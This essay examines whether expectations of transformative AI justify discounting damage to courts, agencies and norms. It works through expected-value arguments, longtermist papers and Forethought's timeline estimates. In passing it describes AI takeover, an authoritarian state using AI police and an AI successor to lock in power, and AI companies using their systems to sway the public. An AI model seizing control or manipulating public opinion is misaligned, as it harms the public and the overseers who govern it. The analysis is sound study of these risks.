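# Does focusing on transformative AI justify discounting the erosion of present institutions?

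## The argument and the terms it depends on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI from causing catastrophic harm, expect transformative AI within years or decades. Some of them conclude that if AI is about to change everything, today's damage to courts, public agencies and political norms matters little. Others, including some in the same field, disagree and think weakened institutions would leave the world less able to govern AI when it comes.

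In February 2025, PBS reported on a video address that Elon Musk gave to a summit in Dubai (*Elon Musk calls for the U.S. to 'delete entire agencies'*, 2025). Musk was then the public face of DOGE, an office that cut spending across the US government. He complained of rule by bureaucrats instead of by the people, and the possible dangers of AI also came up in the talk. By May, Fortune was reporting dozens of lawsuits against the cuts and a looming constitutional fight over money that Congress had approved and DOGE had blocked. Suppose someone who expects transformative AI within five years reads that a regulator has lost half its specialists, or that a minister has ignored a court order. How much, if at all, should this person care about such news compared with news about AI itself?

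### Institutions, erosion and capacity

Institutions here are courts, agencies, legislatures and the norms that restrain people in power. Examples include US federal district courts, which can order the government to release money, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that decides which advanced chips companies may export. One example of a norm is the expectation that a president obeys rulings he dislikes, which matters because judges depend on the executive branch to enforce their orders.

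Institutional erosion is a lasting loss of independence, skill, resources or respect in any of these institutions. The departure of specialists who take years to replace counts as erosion, but a budget cut does not if the next legislature reverses it and the same staff return. Patronage, the filling of public posts by loyalty or connection instead of tested merit, is one common cause of erosion. Democratic backsliding is a narrower term for the gradual weakening of elections, rights and limits on the executive by elected leaders.

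State capacity is a government's ability to decide on a policy and carry it out, through information, skilled staff, money and enforcement. It can come apart from democracy. Singapore has one of the most competent governments in the world, and the same party has ruled it since 1959. Malawi is closer to the reverse: its judges annulled a presidential election in 2020 and voters then removed the incumbent, but the state is poor and struggles to provide basic services. A country that gives up democracy cannot count on becoming Singapore, either. Someone replying to Benton, in *Benton's quick takes*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described authoritarian rule as a gamble in which people hope for something like Singapore and may get something like Myanmar or North Korea. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good.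 Many people in AI safety came to the subject through it.)

The distinction matters in practice for AI because a government that keeps its expert agencies but answers to one man poses a different danger from one that holds clean elections but has nobody left who can test an AI model.

### Three versions of the argument

People who say that institutional damage "doesn't matter, given AI" can mean different things. Two of the versions below discount the damage, giving it little or no weight in the overall judgement. The version about deprioritising gives the damage full weight and concerns only where a person should spend their effort.

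The irrelevance version runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI will arrive soon.
2. Its arrival will either end human institutions, along with humanity, or remake them so thoroughly that nothing of their earlier condition survives.
3. The present condition of institutions has no influence on which of these happens, or on who holds power afterwards.
4. Therefore damage to institutions today has no lasting effect.

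People seldom state premise 3, but the argument fails without it. If AI leads either to extinction or to abundance, and a competent regulator makes extinction slightly less likely, then the regulator's condition today has about as lasting an effect as anything can. This is true even if the regulator itself survives in neither case.

A similar argument has been made about personal finance. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that Musk has called saving for retirement pointless because AI will create a world of abundance. The unstated premise is that the thing being neglected has no effect on how AI turns out. That is obviously true of an ordinary saver's account, but it is disputed for courts and regulators.

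The swamping version concedes more.

1. The weight of a choice depends on its expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes.
2. Transformative AI puts the whole future of humanity at stake.
3. Institutional erosion does real harm, but the harm is limited in size and its effect on how AI turns out is negligible.
4. Therefore anything that improves the odds with AI even slightly outweighs the erosion, which can drop out of the overall judgement.

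People often support premise 2 with strong longtermism, the view that our most important choices are better or worse mainly because of their effects on the far future. The argument doesn't need this view, because an AI catastrophe within a decade would kill enough people who are alive now to support the premise. Whether large stakes cancel smaller ones depends on probabilities as well as sizes, and here too the argument relies heavily on the premise that institutions have a negligible effect on AI.

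The deprioritising version starts from the opposite assessment of the damage.

1. Institutional erosion matters, perhaps enormously.
2. A person or a funder has limited time and money and should spend them where they do the most good.
3. Other people are better placed to defend institutions, or plenty of them are already doing so, or nobody knows a method that works.
4. Therefore this person or funder should work on something else, such as AI safety.

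This conclusion is only about how one person spends their working time. It does not imply irrelevance or swamping, just as a cancer researcher can leave road safety to others without believing that crashes are harmless. Benton's post is a clear example. Benton rejects irrelevance by asking what hope there would be of international cooperation on AI safety if America fell to authoritarian rule, but then worries that the problem may not be very tractable, meaning that extra effort might achieve little.

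The versions also differ in what they imply about conduct. If institutional damage has no lasting effect, there is little reason to avoid contributing to it beyond the short-run harm. Someone who merely gives preventing it a lower priority still has good reason not to contribute to it. In the forum discussion *Is American democracy at risk?*, one commenter thinks effective altruists should not do much to combat authoritarianism, on grounds of tractability and neglectedness, but should end the movement's own occasional minor contributions to it. The argument for deprioritising also cannot hold for everybody at once, since it depends on better-placed people existing and actually doing the work.

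### Who holds which version

Few people have argued in writing that present institutions are irrelevant, and those who have did so informally. The clearest example is *We're all in this together*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The poster writes that history seems to teach that power, economics and politics determine the future, but rejects that lesson: "Turns out, nope!" In the poster's view, almost everything depends on whether people solve the engineering problem of aligning a superintelligent AI (making it pursue the goals its makers intend) before that of building one. If they do, everyone gets utopia, and if they don't, everyone dies. The poster expects this to be settled in about five years at most, and regards money and power as useful only for influencing which problem is solved first.

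The post contains an exception to its own thesis. The poster allows that economics and politics decide who gets to talk to the heads of the AI companies, and the whole plan is to persuade those heads. The poster also accepts that the details of utopia depend on who launches the aligned system, but expects readers to be happy with any of the candidates. The one reply on the page shows that the premises only loosely support the conclusion. Its writer agrees "completely" and then calls for a decades-long ban on general AI development that governments strictly enforce worldwide, which would require more state capacity than almost any policy yet tried.

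*EA and AI Safety Schism*, on the same forum, is more tentative. The writer admits they probably don't know what they are talking about, and suggests that AI better than humans at everything "either kills us all or solves all problems", and so may overtake many other worthy efforts. The writer, who is in their twenties, is also reconsidering whether to save for retirement. Neither post applies the reasoning to courts or agencies by name. Irrelevance is therefore mostly an implicit position on institutional erosion. A reader can infer it from what some people write about AI, but hardly anybody defends it at length.

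Swamping is somewhat better documented. In January 2026 a research project on human resilience in the age of AI asked experts what societies should do to cope. A respondent from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, objected that the questions assumed humans would go on existing. The essay's full title, which begins *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026), continues "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Other efforts at resilience are indeed wasted if extinction comes anyway, but it does not follow that they do nothing to prevent it.

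*Longtermists should work on AI* falls between swamping and deprioritising. The poster claims, with more than 75 percent confidence, that anyone who believes most moral value lies in the future and wants an effective career should consider working on AI or on whatever will positively influence its development. It is unclear from the summary whether defending a court or an agency counts as positively influencing AI's development.

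Most people who say they are setting politics aside are deprioritising it. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety community argues, gives credibility, rather than tractability, as the reason. It compares AI safety advocates to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035, then tweets about zoning reform between appearances before Congress. Her audience begins to wonder how real the asteroid is. The essay argues that each opinion on another issue likewise costs advocates credibility with people who disagree, much as climate activists lost sceptical Republicans by taking sides on everything else. It recommends doing only the "load-bearing" politics that the cause requires, such as licensing, treaties and control over computing power, and keeping quiet about housing, immigration and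 the Middle East.

The advice is sensible for housing, but institutional erosion is harder to classify. A licensing regime needs an agency able to judge applications and a court willing to uphold its refusals, so AI safety may well depend on the condition of both. A commenter under *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* goes further, expecting AI to kill everyone, most likely by first leading to dictatorship, an extreme imbalance of power between people that then turns into something worse. The commenter complains that far too few people in AI safety worry about this.

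Extreme views about the danger of AI don't make present institutions irrelevant either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for two decades, is among the gloomiest writers on AI. Yet in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he rests the remaining hope on a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware that trains and runs the most advanced systems. He argues that shutting down a single company or one country's data centres would not change the outcome. A person can thus believe that AI threatens everyone alive and, for that very reason, that governments able to make and keep a treaty are indispensable. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* supports a similar view from inside the effective altruism movement. It argues that effective altruists should look well beyond traditional AI safety, and it lists the concentration of power in human hands among the neglected problems. (AGI,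 or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.)

### Complaints from outside and inside

Critics have long charged that talk of distant AI draws attention away from present harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debate handles risk, quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this complaint. The fullest recent version is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp object that longtermists treat superintelligence as inevitable, so the public gets to discuss how to align it but never whether to build it. They also object to multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a near-infinite number of future people, because no harm to people now alive, including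 a violation of their human rights, could then outweigh the result. They argue that this reasoning has attracted funding, citing $336 million for AI safety research from Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism.

Loi and colleagues also attribute to the other side what the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse call a "tempting plan": align superintelligent AI first, then let it solve everything else. On this plan, the erosion of present institutions would be irrelevant because any damage could be repaired later. However, Loi and colleagues note that MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some challenges will arrive before superintelligence can help and that some solutions need an early start.

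In the paper's most useful passage, Loi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which human rights violations lead to democratic erosion, erosion leads to failures of coordination, and a world that cannot coordinate cannot deal with threats to its existence. They call this path about as plausible as catastrophe through misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because long chains are hard to model. They offer no estimate for any link, and they say themselves that this claim of bias needs empirical research. The chain is also in tension with their view that the two outlooks must conflict as long as one side gives overwhelming value to preventing extinction. If the links hold, a consistent longtermist has to count democratic erosion as an extinction risk, and much of the apparent clash of moral theories is a disagreement about cause and effect.

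There is some experimental evidence against the claim that warnings about AI's existential risks distract people from its immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In one experiment, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this drop did not recur in the follow-up. These results are evidence about news readers. They have little bearing on foundations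 deciding on grants or researchers choosing careers, where time and money are limited, and the immediate harms named did not include the erosion of institutions.

*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a LessWrong post critical of its own community, describes an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would turn out to be solvable by default. Colleagues answered that the researcher was surely not more than 99 percent certain and should keep working for the sake of the remaining 1 percent. The poster grants that "1% of huge is huge" but thinks people ought to notice when their top priority has arguably become a hundred times less important. If safety matters a great deal but is not nearly the only thing that matters, then the problems that remain once it is solved also matter a great deal, beginning with how a society uses AI systems responsibly.

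A comment under that post defends irrelevance better than either of the posts that assert it. The commenter argues that institutions restrain powerful people only because the powerful depend on everyone else for work and support. Once AI can do all the jobs, that dependence ends. Whoever or whatever is in charge can then take what it likes without consequence, and no constitution will hold, however well it worked the year before. The only protection left is an AI that cares about people who have nothing to offer it. This argument supplies a mechanism for premise 2 of the irrelevance argument, which the slogan about death or utopia does not.

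In a reply to the commenter under *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, the poster distinguishes the end state from the transition to it. The commenter describes the balance of power after AI has taken over the work. The poster is more worried about the transition, when human-led organisations still run the AI systems, states compete and may go to war, and somebody has to decide whose interests the systems serve and who gets a veto. Even if the commenter is right about the end state, institutions could still shape which AI gets built, by whom and under what checks, while they still have any force.

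The remaining questions are factual, and the most basic is whether institutions affect how AI turns out. Irrelevance and swamping both hold only if institutions have no effect, or almost none. If a skilled agency or an independent court makes a disaster even modestly less likely, its erosion is part of the AI problem, and the enormous stakes of AI make that erosion more serious instead of negligible by comparison.

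Damage to institutions also has to last until the hard decisions about transformative AI arrive. If an agency loses its experts in 2025 but rebuilds before then, the loss does little harm in this respect. Present damage therefore matters more if timelines, the forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, are short, because there is less time for repair. The danger grows if AI makes lock-in possible, meaning that a set of rulers, values or rules becomes practically impossible to change. The condition of institutions at that moment could then become permanent.

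The third question is whether anyone can prevent or slow the damage with a reasonable amount of money and effort. The case for deprioritising institutions depends far more on this question than on the other two, and deprioritising them could be sound advice for a particular donor or researcher even if institutions matter a great deal for AI.

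## Expected-value reasoning: when large stakes do and do not cancel present damage

The idea that one enormous stake can outweigh every ordinary concern comes from philosophical work on the far future. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the number of people who could one day live beyond Earth. Even if they were all biological humans, he calculated, every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, might conclude that technology should advance as fast as it can. Bostrom concluded otherwise. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could shift the date of settlement by decades at most, so the chance of getting there at all matters far more than the date. On his figures, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay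 of more than ten million years. (An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth, or to ruin its prospects drastically and for good.)

Ten years later Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the same argument without assuming space travel. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives are still to come. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. He proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

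Bostrom's own discussion of a very large present good suggests that present events still matter, because they can change existential risk. He writes that saving a billion lives has a smaller direct benefit than even a tiny cut in existential risk. But saving those lives would also raise or lower existential risk, and this indirect effect is almost certainly larger than the direct benefit. The preparation he considers most important for the big risks of this century is close to state capacity on a world scale: building up humanity's capacity to deal with those risks, including the ability to mount a strong, globally coordinated response.

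*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper by Greaves and MacAskill, contains the passage that sounds most like permission to discount present damage. It suggests that people evaluating an action can often "simply ignore" its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, at least to begin with, and then use short-run effects as little more than tie-breakers. The paper's argument starts from the total difference a choice makes, tΔS + (T − t)ΔL, where t is the length of the short run in years, T is the length of the whole future, and ΔS and ΔL are the average differences the choice makes per year in the short and the long run. Because T − t is so large, even a very small ΔL can decide the result.

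This advice is about when effects occur, so it isn't a reason to ignore what happens this decade. If a court loses its independence in 2026 and this changes who controls powerful AI from 2035 onwards, nearly all the consequences are long-run effects.

The later, more careful version, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021), argues that in today's most important decisions, every option that is close to best overall is close to best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. It defends this claim for choosing a career and for spending money that isn't restricted to a particular cause, but calls it "far from obvious" whether the claim also holds for ordinary government policy. Greaves and MacAskill look for long-run benefits that come without net harm in the near term, and they deny that their view would have justified the guillotine in the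 French Revolution, so the paper does not support damaging a court for the sake of the long run.

Their argument also concerns political institutions directly. They look for what they call persistent states, which the world would stay in for an extremely long time after entering them. One is extinction, and another is a world in which an authoritarian country builds superintelligent AI first, uses AI police and an AI army to prevent revolt, and passes power to an AI successor that holds the leader's goals. Who governs when such AI arrives should therefore be one of a strong longtermist's top concerns.

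### The comparison written out

Suppose institutional erosion does direct harm D now, such as people losing benefits, rights or legal protection, and also lowers the probability of a good transition to transformative AI by d. If a good transition is worth V more than a bad one, the expected loss from erosion is D + dV.

Suppose V is 1,000,000 and D is 100. These figures, and all those derived from them below, are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the three quantities. The table shows how the total changes with d.

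| Fall in the chance of a good transition (d) | Long-term loss (dV) | Total loss (D + dV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 100 | 200 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 10 | 110 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

At 0.1 percentage points, the expected long-term loss is ten times the present harm. The two are equal at 0.01 percentage points.

Raising V, the value of a good transition, makes the present harm D look smaller, but it increases the expected long-term loss dV in the same proportion, where d is the amount by which erosion lowers the chance of a good transition. If D is 100 and V is 100 million, erosion has to lower that chance by only 0.0001 percentage points for the long-term loss to match the present harm. The size of the stakes therefore cannot establish that erosion is negligible. The swamping argument works only if d is close to zero, which depends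 on how governments affect AI.

How much the erosion of institutions affects a choice depends on the alternatives. Suppose a candidate's AI policy would raise the chance of a good transition by 0.2 percentage points, worth 2,000, but the candidate would also cripple the courts, a loss of 1,100. Electing the candidate would still gain 900. If the policy were worth only 500, electing the candidate would lose 600, though a voter who counted only the present harm of 100 would see a gain of 400. If the policy were worth 100,000, the erosion would hardly affect the choice. A defender of swamping could fairly say that we are in this last situation, but would have to show that such large gains are available and that they conflict with keeping the courts intact, because without that conflict there is no reason to accept the loss of 1,100.

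A funder can give institutional erosion lower priority without discounting its harm. Suppose that a given sum spent on AI safety cuts the risk of a bad transition by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth 100 units, while the same sum spent on institutions undoes 1 percent of the erosion, which is worth 11. The safety work is then worth about nine times as much, even though erosion matters greatly and does most of its harm through AI.

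The ranking would reverse if the money could undo a little over 9 percent of the erosion, or if d were about ten times larger. It would also reverse, narrowly, if AI safety became so well funded that the next sum cut the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, a benefit worth 10. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument, and say they aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

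V may also be much smaller than Bostrom's numbers imply. Harris's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* reports that if existential risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so. A civilisation in great danger every century will probably not last long, so it gains less by surviving this one. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute gives a formula for one version of the model. If v is the value of a century and r is the risk of catastrophe per century, then cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. At a risk of 20 percent, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than the value of five centuries. V also depends on moral views. Bostrom concedes that for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, extinction might be a very important concern, alongside poverty and disease,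 but not a completely dominating one.

A smaller V reduces the long-term loss from erosion, but it also weakens the case that long-term stakes swamp present harm. With V at 10,000 and d at 0.1 percentage points, the long-term loss is 10, so the present harm of 100 makes up most of the total. The money in the earlier example would then do 1 unit of good if spent on AI safety and 1.1 if spent on defending institutions.

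### Futures that are neither utopia nor ruin

So far the comparison has allowed only two outcomes. The forum poster who expected either utopia or death for everyone made the same assumption, and Bostrom has defended a careful form of it. He holds that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls this assumption Dichotomy and argues against it.

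The essay divides an action's effect into two parts. Let p be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if it is avoided. An action's existential impact is the change in p multiplied by the original K, and its trajectory impact is the change in K multiplied by the new p. In one example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control and loss of diversity would make the whole future 5 percent less valuable. If an ordinary surviving future is worth 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95, yet Maxipok recommends accepting it.

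One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will drift towards the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. Another defence is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations come close to. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, and futures could still range from neutral to terrible. The objection most relevant to institutions is that if several groups divide future resources in proportion to their power at the time, the future's value could fall anywhere between zero and the maximum, and small changes in who holds power would matter. A commenter under *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, points out in Bostrom's defence that a rule of thumb can't be true or false. The argument's target,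 however, is the stronger claim that almost everyone who wants to do good impartially should follow the rule.

Erosion can cause a large expected loss even if it doesn't change p, the probability of survival. Suppose someone is certain that courts and agencies can do nothing about a misaligned AI, so that erosion leaves p unchanged. Let p be 90 percent and K, the value of the surviving future, be 1,000,000. If erosion makes that future 0.1 percent worse, for instance by leaving power in fewer hands, the expected loss is 900, or nine times the present harm.

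### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies the split to AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one. Trajectory impact is the improvement in a future without takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Preventing AI-enabled coups is one of the note's examples of trajectory impact.

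The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI, progress is fast, and governments look much as they do now. If it happens by 2035, AI has had a decade to spread through the economy and institutions have had time to adapt, but China may be ahead. If it happens by 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

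Mia and Will then estimate how good the future would be in each case, assuming no takeover. They treat its value as the chance of reaching a near-best future, which they calculate by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on success in the rows above it.

| Mia's / Will's estimates | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
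| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection and bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both rate 2035 highest, 29 to 54 percent above 2027 and 58 to 93 percent above 2045. Mia's rounded factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would narrow the gap with 2045 somewhat. The 2027 scenario loses the most value from extreme concentration of power, meaning that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, and the 2045 scenario loses the most from the greater influence of authoritarian governments.

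Both estimators put the chance of such concentration at about 50 percent if China gains a decisive lead. For a decisive American lead, Will puts it at 10 to 20 percent, depending on the year, and Mia puts it at 22 percent in the 2027 scenario. Neither estimates how much the erosion of American institutions would raise the American figure. If it raised Mia's figure by one point, from 22 to 23 percent, the chance of avoiding concentrated power would fall by 0.85 points, because she gives the United States an 85 percent chance of a decisive lead in 2027. Multiplied by her other three factors, that drop would lower the chance of a near-best future by about 0.23 percentage points, more than twice the d of 0.1 in the worked example.

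These numbers can't support strong conclusions. Forethought calls the document a rough research note and says its simplifying assumptions are too strong. Mia calls the numbers in three of the four rows "illegible guesses", Will is particularly unsure about the last row, and both say they could easily have ranked the short scenario first on another day. Their estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of three to five, mostly because Will doubts that people with good enough values will hold power. They think the important point is the conceptual one, that anyone reducing the risk of takeover should also ask what sort of future they are saving.

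The note suggests that researchers who can start at once probably do most good by preparing for short timelines, while funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, when they could spend large sums well. It also suggests that work on improving a future without takeover is probably most valuable if AI arrives late, since supporting candidates for junior political office, for example, takes years to produce anyone influential. On this reasoning, a person who expects transformative AI by 2027 has grounds to leave slow institutional repair to others because it may not be finished in time, but this is no reason to think the damage matters less.

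### Longtermism about institutions

Most writing on longtermism is about donations and careers. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) set out a version for institutions, in which people judging how good an institution is should often give significant weight to its expected effects on the very long term.

Schmidt and Barrett give several reasons to think that such effects are large. Institutions control enormous resources, such as a US federal budget of roughly $6 trillion in 2022. Good institutions are also "all-purpose goods", useful against a pandemic, a war or an unforeseen danger, whereas a government that exists to enrich a small elite will probably handle most dangers worse. Institutions also tend to last. Schmidt and Barrett cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on vicious cycles, in which a narrow group captures political power, uses it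 to extract wealth and uses that wealth to keep power. New technology could make institutions last even longer, and if AI allows lock-in, it is crucial to have good institutions when that happens.

Institutions that reproduce themselves should be hard to damage, which makes lasting harm less likely, but any damage that does take hold will be equally hard to undo. Schmidt and Barrett offer their arguments as sketches for future research. They also acknowledge that claims about effects over millions of years require more contested assumptions than claims about effects over centuries or millennia, such as the assumption that the risk of extinction will fall to a very low rate if humanity gets through the next century or so. That assumption would also overcome Thorstad's objection and make V large again.

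They explicitly decline to tell individual longtermists to work on institutional change. Their claim is about how to judge institutions, so a researcher can accept all of it and go on studying AI alignment. An earlier version of the paper, *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022), comes closer to practical advice. It distinguishes targeted reforms, which address specific risks, from broad ones, which improve a society's general ability to do well in the long run. It also distinguishes urgent reforms from patient ones, and lists combatting democratic backsliding as broad and urgent. Urgent work makes more sense for people who think the present is an unusually decisive time, as those with short timelines do, and targeted work makes more sense for people who are confident they know what will help. Someone with short timelines therefore has a reason to choose alignment research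 over defending courts if they are very confident in that research, and much less reason if they are less confident.

If the stakes of AI amount to an emergency, governments might also seem justified in using emergency powers and ignoring courts that get in the way. Schmidt and Barrett discuss a similar argument about climate change by the political theorist Ross Mittiga. They think most theorists would deny that a government can make itself legitimate by doing enough good. They add that a perpetual state of emergency should alarm longtermists in particular, because it raises the risk of permanent totalitarian rule.

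### Can anyone estimate d?

Philosophers call the worry that nobody can tell what their actions will do to the far future "cluelessness". This worry is fairly serious for d because even its sign is debatable. An eroded state may fail to regulate AI, but it may also be less able to turn AI against its own citizens. If erosion raised the chance of a good transition by 0.1 percentage points, the total loss in the worked example would become a net gain of 900.

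Greaves and MacAskill separate several forms of the worry. The mildest concerns trivial choices. A trip to the shops may alter which people are born centuries from now, but the shopper has no reason to expect a better result from going than from staying, so the possibilities cancel. They think AI safety funding is different because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to make matters worse. A similar reply works for institutions if someone can give a reason to expect a competent regulator to help more often than it hinders. The reason need not be strong. If there is a 60 percent chance that erosion lowers the odds of a good transition by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 percent chance that it raises them by as much, the expected value of d is 0.02 points, which is worth 200, twice the present harm.

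A deeper version of the worry is that we haven't thought of the considerations that matter most. Medieval longtermists would not have known the value of an early scientific revolution, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a decision-maker can assign some probability to possibilities nobody has imagined and still act reasonably on what is known.

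Greaves and MacAskill have more sympathy with the complaint that the numbers are arbitrary. Their own estimate assumes at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. On their lowest estimate of the number of future people, 10<sup>14</sup>, each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives if it is spent on bednets against malaria. They also give a case in which AI safety does less good than bednets. If the risk and the share of it that the money removes are both 0.001 percent, $100 does as much good as saving 0.001 lives. They call that combination unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious, and they list cost-effectiveness numbers, cluelessness and fanaticism as the weakest points in their case.

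Some philosophers would use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If d could reasonably be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.1 percentage points, the result ranges from a net gain of 400 to a net loss of 1,100, so the calculation can't establish whether there is a gain or a loss. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible range would overturn their conclusion about AI safety. Making the same claim about institutions requires evidence that narrows the range for d.

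None of this helps the swamping argument, because not knowing d is different from knowing that it is close to zero. If cluelessness removes every long-run effect from the calculation, it also removes the benefits of AI safety, leaving only the present harm of 100. A defender of swamping needs good grounds for thinking both that AI safety work helps and that the state of institutions makes almost no difference.

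### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

An expected-value calculation can recommend sacrificing almost anything for a tiny chance of a vast reward. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Critics call such gambles fanatical, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the 2021 paper reports that Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections to their view.

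They reply that refusing all such gambles has a drawback. Imagine a long series of bets, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a much larger prize. Anyone who accepts the first bet but rejects the last must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of an arbitrarily small fall in the odds. They also argue that the probabilities are not so tiny for society as a whole. People wear a helmet or a seat belt against a one-in-a-million risk of death, about the risk of cycling 35 miles or driving 500. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which is ten times greater. But an individual donor who gives $10,000 and has a proportional effect changes the odds by one in ten billion, and few everyday decisions depend on a probability that small.

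The objection applies to both sides of the argument about erosion. If the best estimate of d is one in ten billion, people who defend institutions should rest their case on the present harm, not on d multiplied by all the lives the galaxy might hold. People who discount institutions likewise can't multiply a donor's one-in-ten-billion chance by the same number of lives and declare everything else trivial. Nobody would have to be a fanatic to care about a d of 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand, which would be a hundred times the chance that Greaves and MacAskill attach to $1 billion of safety spending.

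Schmidt and Barrett expect the problem to be less serious for institutions, which typically have a much better chance than individuals of making a difference. In the earlier version, they concede that it may return for individuals who try to shape those institutions. A lawyer who defends one agency in one case will probably not change how the AI transition goes, and neither will a researcher who writes one paper on alignment.

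## Theoretical models of what governing powerful AI requires from a state

Theorists have worked out what a government would need to be able to do to control powerful AI, and how it could lose those abilities. Their work can show how a weakened court or agency might matter and under what conditions it wouldn't. Nobody has measured d, the amount by which erosion lowers the chance of a good transition to transformative AI, and this work can't show how large it is.

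### From a warning to a working rule

Suppose a company is about to train an AI system that could help almost anyone make a biological weapon, and a government wants to prevent it. The government has to learn of the danger, decide on a rule, enforce it on the company and on its own officials, and convince rival governments that it is following the rule.

AI companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. A government can obtain it through technical agencies that can test models, laws that oblige companies to report what they find, and employees who feel safe enough to speak up. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, recommends compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI chips, protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nobody has a reliable way to turn a test score into a level of risk, so the agency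 also needs people who can interpret the scores. Without such people, a company could train and release a dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Rules are no substitute for this capacity. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes effective governance as the capacity to observe, interpret, influence and adapt. Governments already seem weak at obtaining information from companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists incident reporting among the capabilities that lag behind, along with emergency response and cross-border warnings.

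Legislatures normally make the rules, and courts decide who has the authority to make them. Barnett expects AI companies to grow richer and more influential and to lobby against restrictions, perhaps using their own systems to sway the public. A legislature without expert staff then has to rely on the companies it wants to regulate for facts, or hand the decision to the executive.

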